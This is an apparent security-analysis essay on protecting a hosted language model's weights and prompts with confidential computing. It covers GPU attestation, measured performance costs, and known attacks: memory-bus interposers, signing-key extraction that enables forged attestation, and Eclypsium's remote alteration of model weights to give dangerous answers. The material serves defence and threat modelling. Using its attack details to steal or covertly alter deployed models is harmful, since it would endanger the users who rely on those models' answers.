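The driver accepts no work until this program or the customer marks the GPU as ready. A development mode exists for programmers who need the performance counters. According to NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in this mode counts as ready from the start but fails attestation. An operator could therefore leave the counters on unnoticed only if the customer skipped attestation.

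Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. The measurement changes if the operator swaps the inference server for another program, provided that the measurement covers that program, but it stays the same if the operator exploits a bug in the genuine server.

### Following the hospital firm's weights

Suppose the hospital firm's eight GPUs are H100s. The firm encrypts its model before uploading it and keeps the key on a server that the operator doesn't control. The server releases the key only after the virtual machine and the GPUs pass attestation. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement for proprietary models, and the security company Fortanix sells software that checks the attestation and releases the key. If the operator's staff managed the key server, they could give themselves the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key administrator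 among the dangers that confidential computing doesn't cover.

The virtual machine decrypts the model in its private memory, which the GPU can't read. The driver therefore encrypts each block of weights again and puts it in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that both the GPU and the host can access. The GPU copies the block, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. The driver and the GPU set up the keys when they first connected.

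The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches to each block a tag calculated from the key, the contents and a counter. The check fails if the host changes the block, because the tag no longer matches. It also fails if the host resends an old block, because the GPU's counter has since increased.

| Where the weights are | Their form | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's storage | Encrypted with the firm's key | The firm, and anyone who controls its key server |
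| The confidential virtual machine | Readable to software inside it, encrypted in the memory chips | The firm's administrators, and anyone who breaks into the machine |
| The bounce buffer | Encrypted with a temporary key | Only the virtual machine and the GPU |
| The H100's memory | Readable, behind the firewall | The firm's programs, and possibly someone who can probe inside the chip package |

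The virtual machine is the most exposed place, because an attacker can get in without breaking any encryption. For example, the operator's staff could log in with their own key and copy the weights, unless the firm has removed that key.

An attacker could also defeat the processor's protection. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, including attacks in which the hypervisor sends malicious interrupts to the virtual machine. Fixing many of these weaknesses requires firmware updates, which the operator has to install, so the firm should refuse to release its key to a machine with outdated firmware.

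### Links between GPUs on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper's basic confidential mode allows one GPU per virtual machine. The hospital firm's 140 GB of weights don't fit on one 80 GB card, so the firm would need a second mode, Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA includes the switches in the attestation. The operator's software therefore has no role in directing traffic between the GPUs.

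The drawback is that the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption. This traffic normally consists of intermediate results, since each GPU loads its share of the weights from the virtual machine. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that someone with physical access could intercept it, but adds that suitable equipment may be hard to obtain.

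Blackwell's hardware encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another discussion on the forum. The feature took time to reach customers. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month limited each one to a single GPU. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were testing all eight GPUs of a B200 server together.

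A single B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the hospital firm's model would fit on one. That would leave 43 GB for the KV cache, enough for one patient file of 100,000 tokens but not two. The firm would still need several GPUs to serve forty hospitals.

Blackwell also lets several confidential tenants share the switches in a server. Before a tenant's virtual machine starts, the operator's Fabric Manager program assigns it one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two confidential tenants at once on a B300 server, with two GPUs each. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs. In a test of one such pair, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second.

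Yin and Wang point out that the tenant cannot use attestation to check Fabric Manager or the routes it programs into the switches. A dishonest operator might misroute a tenant's traffic. The encryption should keep that traffic unreadable, but the researchers did not test a malicious Fabric Manager. Compared with Hopper, Blackwell thus better protects the data passing through the switches but gives the tenant less control of the switches themselves.

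A confidential tenant doesn't share its GPUs with other tenants. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists GPU partitions and virtual GPUs as unsupported. At a larger scale, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected system of 72 GPUs in the newer Rubin generation.

Blackwell GPUs can in principle work without bounce buffers. With a suitable processor, the GPU can join the virtual machine's trusted area and access its private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. Gu and colleagues report that the Linux kernel gained initial support for this in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid's test system also used them in June.

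### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

Recent papers disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell encrypts data there. Yin and Wang write that the memory is unencrypted but protected by a firewall, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) also describes it as unencrypted. None of them examined the memory directly. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the security worked, while Yin and Wang relied on Gu and colleagues, who had tested an H100.

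NVIDIA's release notes suggest that whether the traffic between a GPU and its memory is encrypted depends on the card. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses GDDR7 memory, in separate chips outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA states that the card encrypts this traffic. NVIDIA describes the B200's confidential mode in almost the same words but doesn't mention memory encryption. The B200 uses HBM, which is inside the package and much harder to tap.

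NVIDIA probably doesn't encrypt the B200's memory, though its release notes don't rule out encryption. Yin and Wang treat the B300's nearly unchanged speed as consistent with unencrypted memory. This is weak evidence, because dedicated hardware can encrypt data with little delay, as it does for NVLink.

The firewall blocks the operator's software in both cases. Encryption matters when someone opens the server and attaches probes to the hardware.

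### What the IBM study found

NVIDIA publishes only part of the software behind confidential mode. In a study first released in 2025, Gu and colleagues modified the open parts of the driver to record its messages to an H100. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. They identified six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU.

The path that carries commands to the GPU's control processor leaked the most. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the details of the queue readable, including pointers to the next command. An operator can use these details to track when commands start and finish. Gu and colleagues warn that an operator might also change the pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands, but they don't report a working attack.

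A second path moves blocks of memory through the same processor. The team recorded 4,394 transfers and found no flaw in the encryption, but an observer could partly infer a transfer's size from its timing. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took much longer.

The driver also sends commands to wipe memory that a program no longer needs. It signs these commands, so the host can't alter them, but it doesn't encrypt them. The signal that the GPU has finished wiping has no protection. A host that forged this signal might make the driver reuse memory before the GPU has wiped it. The damage would be limited, because the GPU also wipes its memory during a reset, before the host regains access to it.

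Two more paths carry error reports and data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory. These paths exposed some pointers and signals but no customer data.

CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, uses the sixth path to carry the weights, prompts and answers. Because its software is closed-source, Gu and colleagues could see it fetch encryption keys but not everything it did with them, so they rated its security as unknown. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the weights, prompts and answers are protected on this path, which is the question that matters most to the hospital firm.

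Later benchmarks suggest that the software encrypts large transfers such as weights. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to a confidential virtual machine and observed 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's encryption instructions, transfers slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Neither test would have detected a small item, such as a setting or an address, that crossed unencrypted.

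Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue details and hiding the timing differences. None of the leaks they found exposed a customer's model or prompts.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly affects calculations inside the GPU. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But the speed at which a single program could copy data to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 GB per second, because each copy has to be encrypted and passed through the bounce buffer.

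Language-model servers make many small copies and normally overlap them with other work, but in confidential mode a program's copies run one at a time. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% when a B300 generated text at full load. When requests arrived at a limited rate, the loss was only 1.1%, because the connection was idle most of the time.

Asad and Grunseid reported a performance loss of 1% to 3% on the B200 with well-tuned software, but 30% to 40% with some standard settings. They traced much of the difference to the commands that start routines on the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test program with 181 such commands per token step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the sequence in advance and started it with a single command, confidential mode made the step only 1.04 times as long.

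The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. When Yin and Wang turned off the overlapping of copies in vLLM, a popular inference server, their GPU produced 4,104 tokens per second in confidential mode and 4,153 without protection, a difference of about 1%. But an unprotected server would normally leave the overlapping on, which raised its output to 4,522 tokens per second. The protected server was 9% slower than that.

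The hospital firm can also expect slower starts. A confidential virtual machine took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with vLLM's standard loader. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. Confidential computing slows training more than it slows running a model. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% when training with eight GPUs, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

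Chrapek and colleagues found performance losses of 4% to 8% when running language models on Hopper H100s. The hospital firm, which has eight GPUs, would lose the equivalent of about a quarter of one GPU at a 3% loss and more than two GPUs at 27%.

Both 2026 studies come from companies that work on confidential computing, Phala and Confidential.ai, which have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. The large effects in those figures are credible, but a 1% difference could be chance.

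### What the operator can still do

Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the model will run. The operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. Doing so doesn't reveal the weights, because the hardware destroys the temporary keys when the machine shuts down or the GPU resets. A government could still stop the service by ordering the operator to take one of these steps.

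The host also decides when the virtual machine's processors run, and it can use this control to spy on the machine. In one attack on Intel's TDX that Gu and colleagues cite, the host interrupts a confidential virtual machine after every instruction and gathers information from its progress.

The operator can also see the timing and size of traffic. While a language model writes, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the virtual machine after each step. In Yin and Wang's tests with 128 simultaneous requests, each transfer was about 512 bytes, or 4 bytes per request. An operator watching the bounce buffer could probably count the steps and estimate how many requests were running. If only one doctor were using the hospital firm's service, the number of steps would give the length of the letter. NVIDIA excludes side channels from its promise.

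It is less clear whether the operator keeps control of the GPU's voltage and clock, which the attack in *Lightning* needs. The host can't go through the driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It might be able to write to the control registers directly, but Gu and colleagues only read them and did not test this. The baseboard management controller is another possible route. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA restricts what the controller can read, but they don't mention commands that change voltage or frequency.

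Asad and Grunseid locked the GPU's clock speed during one of their tests in confidential mode, so someone can still adjust it in that mode. They don't say whether they did this from the host or from the virtual machine. Until NVIDIA documents who controls these settings, a careful customer should assume that the operator may still be able to change them.

### CloakLM: making stolen memory hard to use

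CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, scatters a model's weights in GPU memory. Attackers may still get into the memory, but a copy of it is hard to turn back into a working model. Inference servers normally store weights in long, continuous stretches, often in the order the model uses them. A thief can use this order to tell where each layer begins.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and spreads their weights over random 2 MB pages of GPU memory. The GPU's page tables record where everything is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can move the pages again, for example every 1,000 steps. It also fills idle time on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy the GPU's memory over that connection.

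The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs by copying the memory and trying different arrangements of its pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. This is plausible because 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

A thief might not have to try them all. The hospital firm's weights, for example, are probably close to those of its public base model. Each 2 MB page holds about a million weights, so the thief could compare a sample from each page with the public model and probably find where that page belonged. Jain and colleagues did not test this shortcut, which wouldn't work against a model trained from scratch in secret.

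CloakLM also relies on a trusted host operating system and hypervisor. It is meant to protect against attackers who reach the GPU's memory or connections from outside, such as from another machine in the data centre. An operator who controls the hypervisor could read the page locations from the virtual machine and put the weights back in order. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as making theft harder, and recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing.

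### A promise to users: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Confidential computing can also protect users from the company that provides the AI service. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models too large for a phone. Apple promised that only users, and not even its own staff, could read the requests sent from their devices. The service ran on Apple's own chips at launch.

Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks signed evidence that the server is running software Apple has made public for researchers to inspect. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. Apple could still write flawed software, but it would have to defeat the check to send one customer's requests to a server running unpublished software.

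The hospital firm's arrangement protects the hospitals less, because the firm does the checking and they have to trust it. Its administrators can log in to the virtual machine and read every prompt, and its software may record them. To make a promise like Apple's, the firm would have to give up its access to the running machine, open its software to inspection and let each hospital check the server before it sends case notes.

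## Physical probes and altered firmware

Confidential computing shuts out an operator who works through software. But the operator also owns the building, and the tenant never sees the machine. A technician can open a server during what looks like routine maintenance and fit an extra part. The operator can also tamper with a server before anyone rents it and choose which customer gets it. An intruder might gain similar access by bribing a technician or altering a server on its way to the data centre.

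Researchers have recently attacked from this position. Several university teams defeated Intel's and AMD's memory encryption with cheap devices on the wires between processor and memory. The American security company Eclypsium remotely altered a running model's weights.

### Devices on the memory bus

A server's memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard. The memory bus, the wires between these modules and the processor, carries everything the processor reads or writes outside its own chip. The processor encrypts this traffic for a confidential virtual machine. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or change the traffic.

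An earlier research project put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, so it seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one that hobbyists can build for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a soldering iron. RAND's lowest category of attacker could afford this, but would have no way into the data centre.

Three interposer attacks became public in 2025: Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

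| Attack | Memory type | Protection defeated | Cost of the device | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Redirects addresses |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Records traffic |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Discards writes |

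The type of memory determines which servers each attack threatens. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM apply to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. Servers with H100 GPUs usually have these newer processors, so TEE.fail and DDRop threaten the hospital firm more than WireTap and Battering RAM do.

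### How repetition gives away encrypted data

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. For each 16-byte block it computes

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *P*),

where *P* is the data, *A* the address, *K* the secret key and *C* the ciphertext that travels over the bus. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. An observer can't reverse the encryption but can see when a value comes back.

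If a block can contain only "yes" or "no", its ciphertext has only two forms, and an attacker who learns which is which can read the block from then on. Intel (2025) describes WireTap's method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plain text. The method would not work for reading the hospital firm's weights directly, because a block holds eight 2-byte weights, which allows far too many combinations for a dictionary.

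Cryptographic programs are easier targets because they often pick values from a short list. In a common type of digital signature, the signer chooses a new secret number *k* each time and processes it in small pieces. For each piece, the program looks up one entry in a prepared table. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The attacker learns how each entry looks when encrypted, recognises the one used at each step, and so recovers *k*.

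With *k*, the attacker can calculate the permanent signing key *d*. A signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where *z* is a fingerprint of the signed message and all the arithmetic is modulo a large fixed number. Rearranging gives *d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to extract an Intel attestation key.

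They also needed control of the server's operating system. Their probe observed only one of the machine's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the kernel to place the relevant data on that channel. They also ran the protected program in step with their recording equipment. An outside burglar would find it hard to get both physical access and control of the host software, but an operator already has both. The attack took three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

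AMD had already added a partial defence to Zen 5, which hides a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor so the host can't compile a dictionary through software. A device on the bus can still read the ciphertext, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside such a virtual machine.

### How one stolen key makes false machines look genuine

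The key stolen in TEE.fail certifies the keys that sign a server's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues used it to sign reports with any contents they liked, on machines with no protection. The key came from a server that Intel rated as fully up to date, so installing the latest updates would not have prevented the theft.

If the operator had such a key, it could send the hospital firm's key server a forged report that passes every check, and the key server would release the model's decryption key. The operator could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary server, copy them, and read every prompt that followed.

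An attacker can use the interposer far from the hospital firm's server. They could buy a used server, extract its key at home and use that key in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, so the data centre's guards and cameras would never see the interposer. This works only if the customer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor.

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, although the team didn't extract a key from a GPU. They presented the attestation report of a GPU in a different computer as their own. Such a report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists, but not that it is doing the customer's work. The customer relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check that, and a fake virtual machine can pass on another GPU's report.

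The team demonstrated this with a programming notebook service and a web interface for a language model. Both used dstack, a toolkit from Phala, one of the two companies behind the Blackwell benchmarks. Both services passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. For the hospital firm, this is nearly as bad as a compromised GPU, because the operator would not have to get past the GPU's firewall or probe its memory.

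*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts an equivalent secret, the root seed, from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The attack uses only software, so a manufacturer can't dismiss it as physical. A Milan chip derives its attestation keys from the seed and its firmware version. Someone who has the seed should therefore be able to calculate the key for the newest version too, and a firmware update would not restore trust in that chip.

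### Changing memory instead of reading it

Battering RAM grew out of the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, which made two addresses point to the same place in memory. Intel and AMD responded with checks at start-up. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during those checks. According to The Hacker News (2025), a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. It can then corrupt encrypted data or restore old data. KU Leuven emphasises that limited access to the motherboard is enough for the attack.

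DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which blocks this trick. DDRop, by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, instead makes the memory discard selected writes. The old encrypted data stays in place, and the processor accepts it as current because it still decrypts correctly. The processor has no guarantee of "freshness", meaning that a block holds the last value written there.

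The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains how the attack took control of an up-to-date TDX machine. Intel's trusted firmware clears a new page table by writing empty entries to it. If the attacker's device discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address and read or change protected memory.

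The researchers also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data, leaving the victim no sign of tampering. In another test, they overwrote the launch measurement, the fingerprint of the software that started the machine, so that a virtual machine under the attacker's control could pass attestation without a stolen key. They showed the memory reading and the switch to debug mode only in TDX's default setting, which checks memory integrity less strictly than an optional setting does.

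DDRop is a bigger threat to correctness than TEE.fail. The hospital firm's weights pass through the virtual machine's memory before they reach the GPUs, and the inference server stays in that memory. An operator with a working DDRop device could probably alter the weights or the server, and so change a dose in a letter, although the team didn't test this on a neural network.

### Eclypsium's demonstration on a running model

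On an ordinary server, an attacker needs no device to do this. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (29 October 2026) announced a demonstration with NVIDIA as partner. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes two results. By changing weights remotely, the researchers raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing.

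The attacker must already control "a sufficiently privileged component", according to Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). This could be part of the host's software, its firmware or a management processor. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) identifies the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Unlike a tenant, an operator has access to the host from the start.

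A minute is more than enough time to replace all of the hospital firm's weights. At the speed Yin and Wang measured for unprotected copies to a GPU, an attacker could do it in under three seconds. Preparing the change beforehand takes longer. An attacker could, for example, copy the model, train the copy until it gives the desired answer on one subject, and note which weights changed. Anyone can take as long as they need to do this with an openly published model, and an operator could copy the hospital firm's private model from the machine's memory.

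This gives the attacker much finer control than GPUHammer, and the rest of the model can keep working normally. Geller quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a programming assistant starts to weaken security certificate checks. Tests on other subjects would probably not detect such a change, just as they don't detect the backdoors that GOAT was designed to prevent.

Checking the model file doesn't help, because the attacker changes the copy in memory after the check. Checksums of the weights in GPU memory could reveal a GPUHammer attack, but an attacker who controls the host could alter the checking program or report the expected result.

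NVIDIA's spokesperson replied, according to 何, that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block this route. That answer is reasonable for a server in confidential mode, where the host can neither write to the virtual machine's private memory nor get past the GPU's firewall, but not for an ordinary server, where the IOMMU doesn't restrain the operator. Even in confidential mode, an attacker with physical access and a device like DDRop's could still undermine the virtual machine that the mode depends on.

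Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a platform for scanning the hardware and firmware of GPU servers, advertised in a Business Wire press release, and in December 2025 it joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the time of the demonstration. Still, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and the central claim needs little proof, since software that controls a machine's memory can change what is in it. The two answers shown in the demonstration are weaker evidence that an attacker can reliably steer a model without disturbing the rest of its behaviour.

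### Firmware that survives a change of customer

The baseboard management controller is a useful place for an attacker to hide because it runs its own software even when the main processor is off. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller gives an attacker a lasting foothold that can be difficult or impossible to detect.

In 2019 Eclypsium disclosed Cloudborne, a weakness that let malicious firmware in a server's baseboard management controller remain after the server passed to its next customer. Eclypsium says such an implant also survives reinstalling the operating system. The company has since reported flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers that an attacker could exploit remotely. Eclypsium argues that a backdoor planted that way could control all the software on the server, including language models, as well as the models' training data.

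A malicious tenant who exploited such a flaw would gain much of the operator's access and keep it after the rental ended, as a tenant could also do by altering a network card.

Confidential computing reduces the danger from altered firmware. Intel and AMD exclude the motherboard's start-up firmware from the trusted computing base, so altering it should not expose a confidential virtual machine. But their processors have to check the settings this firmware makes, because a wrong setting in the connections inside the chip could break the protection. The customer depends on those checks covering every dangerous setting.

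### What the promise is worth without physical protection

The chip makers replied that the interposer attacks are outside the protection they offer. Intel cited a 2021 publication that had stated the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fixes because these attacks are outside the protection AMD offers.

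NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, but it promises that data-centre and support staff should not be able to see a customer's weights "through normal platform control". The promise therefore covers technicians who use management tools, but not those who use an interposer.

The exclusion has a good engineering argument behind it. To recognise old data, a processor needs a record identifying the latest version of every block in memory. These records are too large to fit on the chip, so the processor must keep them in the same exposed memory and protect them with further records. The records form a tree whose top stays on the chip. If each record covers eight below it and blocks are 64 bytes long, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 MB of memory and 12 for 1 TB. A single read may require checks at several levels.

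The SGX in Intel's personal computers once had stronger encryption, in which the ciphertext changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, the weaker design for servers raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The hospital firm's 140 GB of weights would have far exceeded the old limit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because it was slow.

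Physical attacks are also hard to carry out on a large scale. An attacker has to reach a particular machine, interrupt its work and avoid the cameras, while someone who finds a hole in a hypervisor can exploit it remotely on thousands of servers. Guarding against physical attacks with locks, cameras and a rule against working alone costs much less than a new memory system. And since no chip can withstand unlimited time in a laboratory, every hardware security guarantee has to exclude some physical attacks.

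The operator runs the locks and the cameras. The case for excluding physical attacks from a threat model is therefore strong against a dishonest employee of an honest operator, but weak if the operator itself is dishonest or under government orders. Stolen attestation keys weaken the case further, because the attacker can do the physical work somewhere the operator doesn't guard.

The remaining guarantee still protects against an intruder who reaches the hypervisor over the network, as happened at NHN Cloud, and an employee who has an administrator's password but no access to the machine room. A small medical software firm is more likely to face these adversaries than a cloud vendor that solders probes into its own servers. This protection seems worth a speed loss of a few per cent, but the firm shouldn't tell its hospitals that the operator cannot read their records.

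Better memory encryption will not arrive soon, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026. Some services have instead begun to check where a processor is located. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers ways to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they control, and Intel notes that owners can already identify their machines by the certificates they hold.

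The strictest version is a list of approved processors. The hospital firm's server probably has two main processors, so the firm's key server could accept reports from only those two. A key from somebody's second-hand server would then be useless. But if the operator supplies the list, the firm is again trusting the operator, which could put a probe on one of the approved machines. To guard against that, the firm would need an independent inspector to examine and seal the server, or its own server in a locked cage.
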